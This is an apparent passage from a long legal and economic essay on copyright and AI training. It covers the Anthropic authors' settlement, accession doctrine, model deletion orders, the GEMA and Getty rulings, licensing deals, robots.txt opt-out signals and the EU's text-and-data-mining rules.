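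Under the test from *Texaco*, the growth of licensing could change the outcome of later cases. When developers were scraping the web in 2019 or 2020, hardly anyone sold licences to train on text, so an author who claimed to have lost a sale would have struggled to name a buyer. Developers have since signed many licensing deals. The US Copyright Office argued in a preliminary report of May 2025 that the fourth factor should count against unlicensed training where licences are available, and may favour the developer where the obstacles to licensing are too great.

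Each deal that a developer signs with one publisher therefore gives other publishers evidence of a licensing market to use against it. A cautious developer may try to describe its payments as fees for fresh articles or access to an archive, and sometimes this will be true. Publishers, however, have a reason to get the word "training" into the contract. The deals are also weaker evidence than they look, because some companies pay partly to avoid being sued. If courts treat those payments as proof of a market, they will strengthen publishers' case in later lawsuits.

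The timing also favours early takers. A company that copied before there was a market can argue that no one lost a sale, but a newcomer that copies the same pages in 2026 cannot argue this as easily. That argument would not protect a developer that copies again for each new model, and a judge might ask whether a market was already likely to develop in 2020. Still, a rule meant to protect authors could end up favouring those who acted before anyone enforced it, as the cut-off dates in the oil and homestead laws did.

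### The $1.5 billion settlement

Anthropic and the authors settled in August 2025. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case from Alsup, approved the settlement on July 20, 2026. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Anthropic pays $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,100 each. By April 2026 owners had claimed 440,490 of the works (91.3%), an unusually high rate for a class action. Owners of 1,802 works opted out.

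The lawyers first asked for $300 million and later for $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín awarded them about $101.6 million, 3.75 times what they would have billed at their usual hourly rates. After that fee and up to about $21 million in expenses, roughly $1.38 billion remains. Divided among the works claimed by April, that is a little over $3,100 each, before interest. Authors and publishers share the money for each book, so an author who splits it evenly receives about $1,560.

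Some authors objected that the payment was far too small when a jury could have awarded up to $150,000 per work. Martínez-Olguín replied that they might also have received nothing. Anthropic had already asked an appeals court to review the decision to let them sue as a class, and courts have doubted whether a multi-billion-dollar award of statutory damages to a huge class would be constitutional. The payment is four times the minimum award of $750, which is also the most common.

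The $1.5 billion settlement was more than Anthropic's revenue of $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, when the company agreed to pay. In the same quarter of 2026 its revenue was $17 billion, according to a securities filing, so the settlement equaled about eight days' revenue. Anthropic made an operating loss in the 2026 quarter, so the settlement can't be measured as a share of its profit. But for a company growing this fast, a fixed sum for past conduct soon becomes small relative to its revenue. A royalty of even 1% of revenue would have raised $170 million in that quarter alone.

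The settlement is also best understood as a penalty for piracy, not a price for training. Anthropic stated that it had not trained any commercially released language model on the pirated files from the two libraries in the case. At $20 a copy, one of each listed book would have cost less than $10 million, a fraction of the settlement. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer could buy those copies, scan them and train on them without paying the authors anything more.

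#### Who the settlement left out

To be on the list, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number. Its owner also had to have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. These requirements excluded a great many of the seven million pirated copies, although some of those were duplicates. Copyright exists without registration, but an owner generally has to register in time to claim statutory damages. Otherwise, the owner has to prove an actual loss or the infringer's profit from the book. For one pirated copy, the provable loss might be the price of the book.

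Large American publishers routinely register their copyrights. Self-published writers often don't, and foreign publishers have little reason to consider it. Several Italian publishers, including Garzanti and Longanesi, were among those who objected to the settlement's terms. Martínez-Olguín answered that owners outside the class had kept their rights and could bring their own suits. That is correct, but a lawyer will rarely take a case over the price of a paperback, and without statutory damages even thousands of such owners together would pose little threat to a developer.

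A homesteader who failed to file at the land office could lose a farm to someone who had. Similarly, some authors were left out of the settlement because they had not registered their copyrights, although they held the same rights and had suffered the same loss as those who received $3,100. Many of them wrote their books years before anyone trained a language model, when registration seemed to offer them nothing.

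#### What Anthropic did and did not buy

The owners on the list gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of their books, including for training. They kept any claims about Claude's output or about Anthropic's conduct from August 25, 2025, onwards. If the company trains a new model on one of these books, the owner can sue again, although Anthropic would point to Alsup's ruling that such training is fair use.

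Unlike the oil operators who settled with Congress in 1920, Anthropic did not agree to share future income. It must destroy the pirated files. One objector also asked for the models to be deleted, but Judge Martínez-Olguín held that the settlement could not provide that.

### Appeals and pending suits

Because the settlement ended the case, no appeals court has reviewed Alsup's ruling on training. Class members whose objections failed had thirty days to appeal, but an appeal would concern whether the deal was fair to the class, not whether training is fair use. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* could not ordinarily appeal until the court had also resolved their downloading claim. Alsup's and Chhabria's opinions are therefore persuasive authority at most, and other judges in their own court may disagree with both.

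The affirmance did not end the Ross case, which had gone to the Third Circuit early on two questions that Bibas certified. The amount of damages, for example, is still undecided. Ross has until late December 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, or longer if it first asked the Third Circuit to reconsider. The ruling binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, while most of the large AI cases are in California and New York.

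Authors, news organisations and music companies have filed dozens of other suits, the largest group of them against OpenAI. The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023. In April 2025 a panel of judges sent that case and several brought by authors, including *Tremblay*, to one Manhattan judge, Sidney Stein, for the stages before trial.

The Times has a stronger case than Bartz had on at least two points. Its complaint included a hundred examples in which, it said, a model had repeated Times articles almost word for word. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had used contrived prompts, but the examples still raise the question of copied output, which Alsup did not have to answer. OpenAI has also paid other news publishers for their material, so the Times can point to real buyers to support its claim of lost licence fees. It will be arguing under the law of the court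 that decided *Texaco*, where an existing market carries considerable weight. OpenAI's best answer is that court's later exception for transformative uses.

Music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023, saying that Claude reproduced song lyrics. Websites commonly pay for licences to print lyrics, so the publishers can point to an existing market instead of having to prove that one is about to appear. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of their characters. The studios can win at least part of their case without showing that training was unlawful, because a recognisable Darth Vader can infringe however Midjourney made it.

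Authors who rely on dilution have a harder task because they need sales figures that separate AI's effect from everything else that changes book sales. The evidence should improve as machine-written books spread, but the harm will have grown by then. Novelists who sued in 2023 could show almost no lost sales, but those who wait for better evidence may lose some of their claims, because American copyright law generally allows three years to sue.

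## Deleting datasets and models built from others' work

An author who sues in time and wins can ask the court for money and for an order making the developer destroy its copies of her work, and perhaps also the model trained on them. Judges faced a similar question long before computers, whenever someone made something valuable out of another person's material. They used a doctrine called accession to decide who owned the result.

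### Barrel hoops and whisky

The Michigan Supreme Court's *Wetherbee v. Green* (1871) concerned 158,000 barrel hoops that George Wetherbee had made from black ash trees he bought from a man named Sumner. Before buying, Wetherbee got a title summary from a firm of land agents, and it showed that Sumner and George Green owned the land together. But Sumner had already sold his share, and Green and the new co-owners sued Wetherbee for the hoops. The hoops were worth almost $700, and Wetherbee offered to show that the standing trees had been worth only $25.

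In *Wetherbee v. Green*, the trial judge refused to hear this evidence and gave the hoops to the landowners. Justice Cooley's opinion ordered a new trial. If Wetherbee could prove he had made an honest mistake, he could keep the hoops and pay damages for the trees, which amounts to a liability rule.

Owners can normally take their property back even if someone else has improved it. Some judges had made an exception only where nobody could recognise the original material. Cooley found this unsatisfactory, because a man who turned corn into malt would keep the malt, while the builder of a church organ would lose it over one recognisable piece of wood. He looked mainly at how much value each side had contributed. Giving the landowners the $700 of hoops made from their $25 of trees would have given them 28 times the value of the trees.

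Someone who made goods from another's property in good faith could still lose them without compensation. In *Isle Royale Mining Co. v. Hertin* (1877), woodcutters crossed a boundary by mistake, cut cordwood and stacked it beside a lake, where the landowner took it. Their labour accounted for about two-thirds of the wood's value, but Cooley held that the landowner owed them nothing for it.

A deliberate taker could lose even what he had added. In *Silsbury v. McCoon* (1850), New York's highest court held that the owner of some corn was entitled to the whisky a wilful trespasser had made from it. Cooley did not decide whether Michigan would follow that rule, but he noted a similar one for mixtures. If a man deliberately mixed his grain with a neighbour's and nobody could separate them, he lost the whole heap.

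### Applying the test to a model

Accession does not govern AI training directly, because an author still has her book after a model is trained on it, whereas Wetherbee used up the trees. But before anyone destroys a model, it is sensible to ask whether its developer acted in good faith and how its value compares with that of the works used to train it.

A developer that copied open web pages in the belief that this was fair use looks a little like Wetherbee, although Wetherbee checked the title first. A developer that knowingly downloaded pirated books looks more like the distiller. Relative value is harder to judge. One novel contributes almost nothing to a frontier model, but the model could not exist without the text as a whole. One small group had owned all of Wetherbee's timber, so Cooley never had to choose between measuring one owner's contribution and measuring everyone's. The whisky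 rule would be unworkable here because it would make millions of authors joint owners of one model.

In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) proposes using accession to assign autonomous AI systems to any originator who can be traced, because this preserves the incentive to invest. The same reasoning could help an author whose work can be traced in a model, but usually only the developer is easy to trace.

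### What Anthropic must destroy

*Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (Nelson, Geman and colleagues, 2026), filed by the plaintiff authors' lawyers, sets out the destruction term in the Anthropic case. The company must destroy the files it downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies that came from them. It has 30 days from the final judgment, but gets longer if a court has ordered it to preserve the files, for example as evidence in another lawsuit. It must then certify in writing that it has destroyed them.

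The term does not apply to any trained model, and Anthropic says that none of its commercial models was trained on the pirated files. Its statement does not cover models it built but never released. An unreleased model could have written or graded training text for a later one, though the statement's wording is not evidence that this happened.

Anthropic loses little by destroying the files, since it keeps the books it bought and scanned and can buy a copy of almost any title it loses. The authors gain some assurance that the company will not use the pirated copies again.

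### Destruction under the Copyright Act

Section 503 of the US Copyright Act lets a judge impound infringing copies while a case is pending and order their destruction in the final judgment. The power also covers "plates, molds, matrices, masters" and other articles that can reproduce the copies.

Congress wrote the Copyright Act's destruction provision with printing plates and record presses in mind, so a copyright owner who wants a model destroyed has to show that its weights fit the provision's wording. She can argue that the weights contain a copy of her work, or that they are an article for reproducing it. Either way she needs evidence that the model can produce the work, and the authors who sued Meta could get only about 50 words of their books out of Llama. Showing that the developer broke the law while training the model may not be enough, because the provision does not expressly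 cover everything made using an infringing copy.

The judge can also refuse to order deletion. The Supreme Court ruled in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case, that winning a lawsuit does not automatically entitle the owner to an injunction, and courts have applied the same approach to copyright. The New York Times, in its 2023 complaint, asked the court to order the destruction of all OpenAI and Microsoft models and training sets that contain its work. A judge would have to weigh that request against the interests of the millions of people who use the models for purposes unrelated to the newspaper.

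### Orders from the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has already made companies delete models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about facial recognition and had kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photographs and any models or algorithms it had developed, even partly, with users' photographs.

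The following year WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled over a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The government alleged that they had collected children's data without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. The companies paid a $1.5 million penalty and had to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid settled over security cameras whose facial recognition had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. It had to delete the images and the models built from them, and it agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years.

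These orders show that a regulator can demand the deletion of a model as well as its data. But all three companies agreed to the terms, so no court had to decide how far the FTC's power extends. The FTC also based its cases on broken promises, unfair treatment of consumers and a children's privacy law, whereas most developers that scraped a novelist's website had promised her nothing.

The Everalbum order also did little to undo the company's head start. By the time it settled, the company had closed the app, renamed itself Paravision and, it said, released a facial recognition model trained without the app's photographs. It lost an old model but could keep its engineers, its customers and what it had learned.

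Deletion suits privacy cases better than copyright cases. If a parent wants a company to stop using her child's weight records, destroying them gives her what she asked for, but a novelist usually wants to be paid, which deletion doesn't accomplish.

### Memorised lyrics in Munich

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London, ruling a week apart, disagreed on whether a model's weights are a copy of the works it was trained on.

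GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had tested ChatGPT on nine songs with simple prompts, such as a request for the chorus of "Atemlos". The chatbot returned the lyrics, sometimes exactly and sometimes slightly changed. Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court accepted this, without examining the training data, as proof that the model had memorised the songs. It held that the lyrics were physically fixed in the model, and that this was a copy even though users needed a prompt to see it. The court rejected OpenAI's objection that ChatGPT merely strings together likely words and does not always give the same answer.

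European law allows some copying for text and data mining. The court thought this covered collecting text and making it machine-readable, but not the copies that training leaves in the model.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in the model and in its answers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. OpenAI also had to disclose how much it had used the lyrics and what it had earned from them, and to pay damages. HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI* adds that the ban on storing the lyrics covers infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI therefore did not have to delete whole models. It could remove the lyrics, buy a licence or, probably, run the models from servers abroad and block the lyrics in answers to German users.

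Moving training abroad may not help developers if a later ruling by the same court stands. On July 31, 2026, the court (LG München I, 2026) forbade Suno, an American company whose AI generates songs, to copy five songs and the chorus of a sixth for training, even in the United States. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges applied American fair-use law and found that Suno had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions to get the music. They compared the model to an MP3 file, which lacks some of the original sound but is still a copy.

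Neither German ruling is final. *KI-Urteil* (2026), an article published by the music site laut.de on the day of the Suno judgment, reported that OpenAI's appeal was still pending.

### Getty's pictures in London

Getty Images, a photo agency, had sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reports that during the trial Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training happened in the UK. Getty still claimed that the model's weights were an infringing copy that Stability had imported into the country.

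Getty won several steps of that argument. The High Court held that an "article" under the import rules could be intangible (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* adds that offering the weights for download in the UK counted as importing them. If the weights had been an infringing copy, Stability would have had reason to know it, partly because its staff had discussed how often Getty's watermark appeared. But the judge held that the weights were not a copy, describing them as "purely the product of the patterns and features" that the model had learned (quoted in Wiggin, 2025).

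The two courts had different evidence before them. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty never argued that Stable Diffusion stored its pictures. Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy because making them would have infringed copyright, whether or not they held any of the pictures. In the other case, GEMA had shown that the model reproduced its lyrics.

A model can also memorise some works and not others. In 2023 a team led by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini generated 175 million pictures from the captions of 350,000 images that appeared many times in Stable Diffusion's training data, and found only about a hundred near-copies. If courts require proof that each work was memorised, the rule will favour the owners of hit songs and famous pictures, which appear on thousands of web pages. The writer of an obscure book will probably find no trace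 of it in the model, even though the developer copied it in the same way.

In December 2025 the High Court allowed Getty to appeal over the meaning of "infringing copy" because the answer could have far-reaching consequences for AI models and other software. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in November 2026 that the Court of Appeal would hear the case that week. The appeal does not revive the training claim. The High Court's follow-up judgment in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* dismissed the claims Getty had abandoned, after pursuing them until closing submissions "at vast expense". The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that developers can train outside the UK to stay beyond the reach of its copyright law.

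The Munich court had expected the EU's Court of Justice to clarify some of the European rules in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. On November 3, 2026, the Advocate General, who advises the EU court, gave a non-binding opinion that chatbots may infringe press publishers' rights when they retrieve and reuse articles in real time, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. What a model's weights contain is a separate question.

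### What deletion would change

Suppose a developer spent $500 million training a model that earns $1 billion a month. If a court orders the model's deletion and the developer needs four months to train a clean replacement, it loses $4 billion in revenue and spends another $500 million on training. But if most customers have already moved to a newer model, the order costs the developer very little. The second case is more likely because lawsuits are slow. GEMA's evidence against OpenAI came from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and OpenAI will have sold several later models by the time a court decides its appeal.

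A deletion order could also cover successor models, but deciding which ones count would be difficult. OpenAI used text written by three earlier models to train GPT-6 Astra. If one of those models had been trained on infringing copies, GPT-6 Astra might have benefited from the copies without being trained on them directly. An order that followed every such link might require deleting everything the company sells, but stopping at the first model would let the company keep the gains passed on to later ones.

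Developers would prefer to remove only the disputed work, but every training text adjusts the same billions of numbers, so no weights belong to one book. The surest method is to train the model again without the disputed work. In 2023 two Microsoft researchers tried a faster method on a version of Meta's Llama 2. It took about one hour of processor time to make the model appear to forget the Harry Potter books, compared with more than 184,000 hours to train the original. Other researchers soon extracted some of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. Even a method that completely removed the books' influence would leave what the model had learned from reviews, fan sites and quotations.

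Removing one book also gives its author little leverage, because the model works just as well without it. The threat of destroying the whole model gives the author far more. If there is a 2% chance that a court will destroy the $500 million model over one book, the developer should be willing to pay up to $10 million to avoid the risk, even if a licence would have cost $1,000. Cooley objected to this kind of overpayment, and the threat will not be credible before judges who share his view. Destroying the model is easier to defend when the owner represents a large share of the material, as a collecting society might, or when the developer knew it had no right to copy.

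For most owners, the threat of damages is more useful than deletion. ArentFox Schiff's *Judge Pauses Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Settlement* argued in September 2025 that potential damages can far exceed the cost of early licensing, and that the risk of class actions may push developers to license works even when they have a fair-use defence. Anthropic paid its settlement even though none of its commercial models were at stake.

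A deletion order against one developer could also help its rivals more than it helps the authors. Customers who lost access to the model would switch to a competitor, which may have scraped the same pages and would owe the authors nothing under that order.

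## Licensing deals, access controls and the European opt-out

Some developers began paying for text and pictures before any court had decided what they owed. Reddit disclosed in February 2024, as it prepared to go public, that it had signed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million over two to three years. That May, News Corp made a five-year deal with OpenAI, which its own newspaper, The Wall Street Journal, valued at more than $250 million, including credits for OpenAI's products. While suing OpenAI, The New York Times licensed its articles to Amazon in 2025 for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year. The picture library Shutterstock earned about $104 million from AI developers in 2023. Universal Music settled its lawsuit against the song generator Udio in October 2025 and agreed to license a new service, but neither company disclosed the price.

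Most contracts are secret, and publishers are more likely to announce large fees than small ones, so these sums are probably a poor guide to what an ordinary seller gets.

A contract may cover an old archive, a feed of new articles, or permission to quote articles in a chatbot's answers. A developer that has already scraped the archive has little reason to pay for it, except to avoid a lawsuit. But it cannot have scraped articles that are not yet published, so a publisher's bargaining power comes mainly from its future work. Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, reports a recent deal that follows this pattern, in which Yahoo became the first customer of the Internet Licensing Collective, which pays publishers when AI search uses their content.

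### What reaches the people who made it

Reddit's users receive nothing from its licensing contracts. Reddit expected the contracts to bring in at least $66.4 million in 2024 and had about 73 million daily users, so an equal split would have given each user roughly 90 cents.

In 2024 HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 a title to let an AI company train on their books for three years, half of the $5,000 the company would pay. The authors could refuse, and the offer was more than the roughly $1,560 an author will receive from an Anthropic settlement payment that is split evenly. Academic authors had less say. Taylor & Francis expected about $75 million from AI deals in 2024, and some of its authors complained that nobody had asked them. Le Monde has said it gives its journalists a quarter of its income from such deals.

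A creator's share therefore depends mostly on a contract with a publisher or platform, often signed before anyone was selling training data. For example, someone who gave up all rights to a journal article in 2010 cannot now license that article as training data.

### Whether licensing favours the rich

Critics of licensing say that only the richest developers can pay. This is clearly true of large fixed-fee deals, since a university laboratory cannot spend $25 million a year on one newspaper, as Amazon can. Charging by the page helps less than one might expect. Common Crawl's monthly archives usually hold more than two billion pages, and at one cent a page, two billion pages would cost $20 million, about what Anthropic took in every three hours in the third quarter of 2026.

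But free copying doesn't put developers on equal terms either. A frontier model needs so much computing power that $20 million for text is a small part of its cost. The charge would matter most to universities and small companies training modest models. Sellers could charge them less, but would have to keep the discounted copies from reaching large developers.

The claim that licensing favours publishers with large catalogues also holds up. Suppose a contract costs each side $20,000 in legal fees. A newspaper group with a $25 million archive can easily absorb that, but a local history site whose pages would fetch $1,000 will never get a contract. A collective avoids this problem by negotiating once for everyone, though its payments may still be small. Spotify pools its revenue and divides it by share of listening. If a collective divided $10 million by share of sources supplied, a site that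 supplied one in every 10,000 would get $1,000.

Publishers can also refuse terms together. In October 2026, Meta postponed new commercial terms by a month after publishers jointly objected to its use of their content (Guaglione, 2026, *Meta delays rollout of updated commercial terms amid publishers' collective pushback*). The delay was short, but a small publisher objecting alone would probably not have won one.

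### Robots.txt and the shared signal

A publisher can charge for access only if it can refuse access. The easiest way to refuse is robots.txt, but compliance is voluntary. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that some scholars think ignoring the file could support a contract or tort claim, though American judges have been wary of enforcing terms that a visitor never clicked to accept. In December 2025 Judge Stein, who is handling the cases against OpenAI in New York, compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass and rejected an argument that ignoring it amounts to breaking a digital lock, which federal law forbids.

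The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has been working on a common vocabulary for stating AI usage preferences. Keller and Thomson (2025), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, write that preferences "do not themselves create rights or prohibitions". Their draft allows recipients to ignore a preference for reasons such as research, preservation or accessibility.

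On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a simpler signal for refusing AI training, which Kevin Kelley, an Anthropic engineer, had submitted to the IETF. Until then a site had to name each company's crawler separately. The new signal lets a site owner refuse AI training in general with one entry in robots.txt, and make exceptions for particular pages. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that Microsoft will honour it from February 1, 2027, and Google from early 2027. Anthropic has started building support for it. OpenAI, in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, describes the effort as voluntary and promises to adopt the signal "in the coming months".

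Publishers' representatives have criticised the signal. In *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, Abu-Fadel (2026) quotes Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive, who calls the signal "window dressing" and notes that the four companies have not promised to stop buying from other scrapers or using Common Crawl. Alex Springer of SPUR, a publishers' standards group, objects that the draft treats training as allowed unless a publisher says otherwise. Meta has not committed to the signal.

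The same article reports that the four companies' crawlers made about a billion requests to some 50 publisher sites in 30 days, and that only 0.15% of them were for robots.txt. The low share is weak evidence that the crawlers ignored the file, because a crawler can read it once and then fetch thousands of pages. It amounts to about 1,000 checks per site per day, but doesn't show whether the crawlers then obeyed the file.

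A stronger objection is that the signal covers only training. Publishers increasingly worry about "grounding", in which a chatbot fetches pages while it answers a question. Google says it will also apply the signal to grounded answers in Gemini, and Microsoft is adding a separate preference for grounding. Microsoft warns that sites that refuse grounding may become less visible in its AI products.

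### Blocking crawlers and charging them

Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for millions of websites, can block a crawler before it reaches a site. In July 2025 it also began testing a service that charges crawlers. The site owner sets a price per request, and a crawler gets either the page or a message saying that payment is required. TollBit sells a similar service. In September 2025 a group including Reddit and Yahoo launched Really Simple Licensing, a format for publishing a site's terms so that software can read them. A site can ask for credit, a fee for each crawl, or a fee each time an AI system uses its content in an answer.

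Charging AI crawlers for access is worth little to most sites. The publisher described earlier would lose $7,000 a week in visitor revenue by blocking them, so at one cent per request it would need 700,000 paid requests a week to break even.

Blocks can also fail. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to get round them, which Perplexity denied. Search engines are a harder problem because hardly any site can do without appearing on Google. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training, while under 1% refuse search. In September, Cloudflare dropped a plan to block Google's main crawler on the sites that refuse training. Those sites will instead get a robots.txt rule, which is a request that crawlers can ignore.

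Like a new rule in robots.txt, blocks and tolls do nothing about pages that a developer has already saved.

### Suing for trespass

Atkinson (2025), in *In the Mood to Exclude*, wants courts to back up such barriers with trespass to chattels, a claim against someone who interferes with another person's movable property. American companies tried it in the early days of the web. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal judge ordered a price-comparison site to stop sending robots to eBay about 100,000 times a day. The robots used only a small part of eBay's capacity, but he thought it would harm the servers if others did the same. In 2003 California's Supreme Court ruled against Intel, which had sued a former employee for sending critical emails to thousands of its staff. The court found no trespass because the emails had not damaged or slowed Intel's computers.

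After that ruling, a site usually had to show that a scraper had harmed its servers, which is difficult with modern servers. Atkinson thinks courts are looking at the wrong property. He treats the whole website, including its domain name and its ability to attract visitors, as what the owner controls. The *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American law that judges often follow, recognises harm to a chattel's value or condition. If an AI company gets past a serious barrier, copies the pages and then answers readers' questions itself, the site is worth less even though its servers still run normally. Atkinson compares this to going through someone's backpack to copy a poem, when the backpack is not open to strangers even if they leave the poem behind.

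The comparison with trespass works for the crawler's entry to the site. It is less convincing for the harm, because most of the lost value comes from the chatbot's answers, not the crawler's visit. Nobody would call it trespass if a person read every page legally and then started a better site, though that would reduce the first site's value in the same way.

A claim like Atkinson's also has to avoid conflicting with federal copyright law, which overrides state-law claims that amount to a right against copying. In 2024, Judge Alsup dismissed a lawsuit by X, formerly Twitter, against a scraping company partly for this reason. X did not own its users' posts, and he would not let it use state law to create a private copyright system. Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic, which includes claims for trespass, breach of contract and unjust enrichment, faces a similar difficulty. Reddit made no copyright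 claim because its users own their posts.

If Reddit wins on trespass, the money will go to Reddit. Authors who publish on other people's sites would gain nothing, because the right belongs to the site. Unlike a toll, trespass could bring damages for past visits. But Atkinson's version requires the scraper to have got past a real barrier, and few sites had one when developers collected the data for their early models. That version would also give the site owner no claim to the copies or the weights.

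### The European exception, step by step

In the European Union, Article 4 of the 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market can give a website's refusal legal force.

EU law lets rights holders forbid even temporary copies of their work, and a developer makes copies when it downloads, cleans and processes text. Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, argues that training itself does not reproduce the work because it only encodes statistical patterns. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, argues that training does involve copying. If he is right, a developer needs a copyright exception to train on a work without permission.

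Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, copy works without payment for text and data mining, which the directive defines as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form". They may keep the copies for as long as the mining requires, but they must have lawful access to the works. According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), Szpunar thinks this requirement rules out using obvious piracy sites and getting around technical barriers. Anthropic's pirated library would not meet this requirement.

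The exception does not apply if the rights holder has expressly reserved, "in an appropriate manner", the right to mine the work. For material online, the directive gives machine-readable means as an example. After a valid reservation, a company needs a licence to train on the work.

In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, Article 4 gives the developer the entitlement for free until the owner objects, and then protects the owner with a property rule. A separate exception, Article 3, lets universities and other research organisations mine works for scientific research, and owners cannot opt out of it. Public laboratories can therefore mine works that companies would have to negotiate for once the owner has opted out. Companies can also benefit indirectly from the research exception. Courts in Hamburg have let LAION, a German non-profit, rely on it for a dataset of links and captions, and companies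 train image generators on LAION's datasets.

Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, argues for the opt-out over a rule requiring developers to get permission for every work. Meta funded the study, but Biga acknowledges that easier access to training data means "smaller direct benefits for data owners". Biga thinks the wider economic gains may justify this.

### What counts as a reservation

Courts disagree about what an owner has to do to opt out. In a Dutch case, the news publisher DPG Media had used robots.txt to exclude several named AI crawlers, but not the one belonging to HowardsHome, the company it was suing, and the court did not accept this as a general reservation. A Danish court accepted words in a policy on a public web page, according to Garrigues, a law firm. In Hamburg, the trial court in the LAION case suggested in 2024 that ordinary language might be enough, since software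 can now read it. The appeal court decided in December 2025 that the website's terms had not been machine-readable when LAION used the picture in 2021.

Mondaq's *AI and the Redefinition of Law in Code* describes a choice between treating a reservation of rights as a statement to people and treating it as an instruction to machines. Szpunar takes a middle position. He accepts robots.txt, including Google's control for AI training, and thinks site terms could work if current crawlers reliably understand them.

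Whether an opt-out counts as machine-readable should depend on what crawlers could read when the developer copied the work, because neither rightsholders nor developers can follow a standard that does not exist yet. Under this test, the law becomes stricter for developers as their models improve. For example, a company selling a chatbot that can summarise a contract will struggle to argue that its crawler cannot understand "no AI training".

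A reservation does not make a developer's earlier lawful copies unlawful. An owner can argue that loading an old archive to train a new model copies the work again, so a reservation posted in the meantime should apply to the new copy. Developers will answer that Article 4 lets them keep copies for as long as they need them for text and data mining.

### The AI Act's copyright duties

Article 4 sets out how an owner can refuse but gives her no way to find out whether a developer complied. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including finding and respecting reservations, and to publish the training-data summary described earlier. The Act's preamble says the copyright policy should apply wherever the company trained the model, even if that was outside the EU.

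These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the limit would be $1.5 billion, as much as Anthropic's settlement, though authors would receive none of the fine. The 46 models for which the AI Accountability Lab could find no summary are an obvious place to start, though developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for any released before August 2025.

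OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic signed a voluntary code in 2025 that commits them to obey robots.txt and avoid piracy sites. Meta refused to sign, but the law still applies to it.

The Act does little about copying that has already happened. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers of older models do not have to retrain them or remove the effects of particular material if doing so is impossible for past actions or disproportionately burdensome. This effectively grandfathers the early models. Szpunar suggests that owners use the summaries to check whether developers respect reservations, but those published so far are too vague for that.

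### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

The first case on generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice concerns a news article about a Hungarian singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Like Company, which runs a news site about the lake, published the article in July 2023. Someone later asked Google's chatbot to summarise it. The answer mentioned a pool 25 metres long and critics' concerns, neither of which was in the article, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*. Like Company sued Google over the chatbot's training and answers, relying on the right that the 2019 directive gives press publishers over online use of their articles. It does not claim copyright in the articles.

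A Budapest court asked the Court of Justice four questions, two of them about training. Advocate General Szpunar advised the judges not to answer those two, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He reasoned that there is no evidence that Google trained on the articles, and that training is not an "online use" of them. In case the judges disagree, he added that Article 4 generally allows training.

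He takes the chatbot's answers more seriously. A chatbot may repeat the facts in a news story, but it can infringe the publisher's right if it gets round a paywall or copies the article's telling so closely that readers no longer need the original. He rejects Google's argument that publishers consent to this by leaving articles open. Under his test, the dolphin summary probably doesn't infringe, partly because so much of it was invented. Like Company could therefore lose on its own example but still win a rule that helps other publishers.

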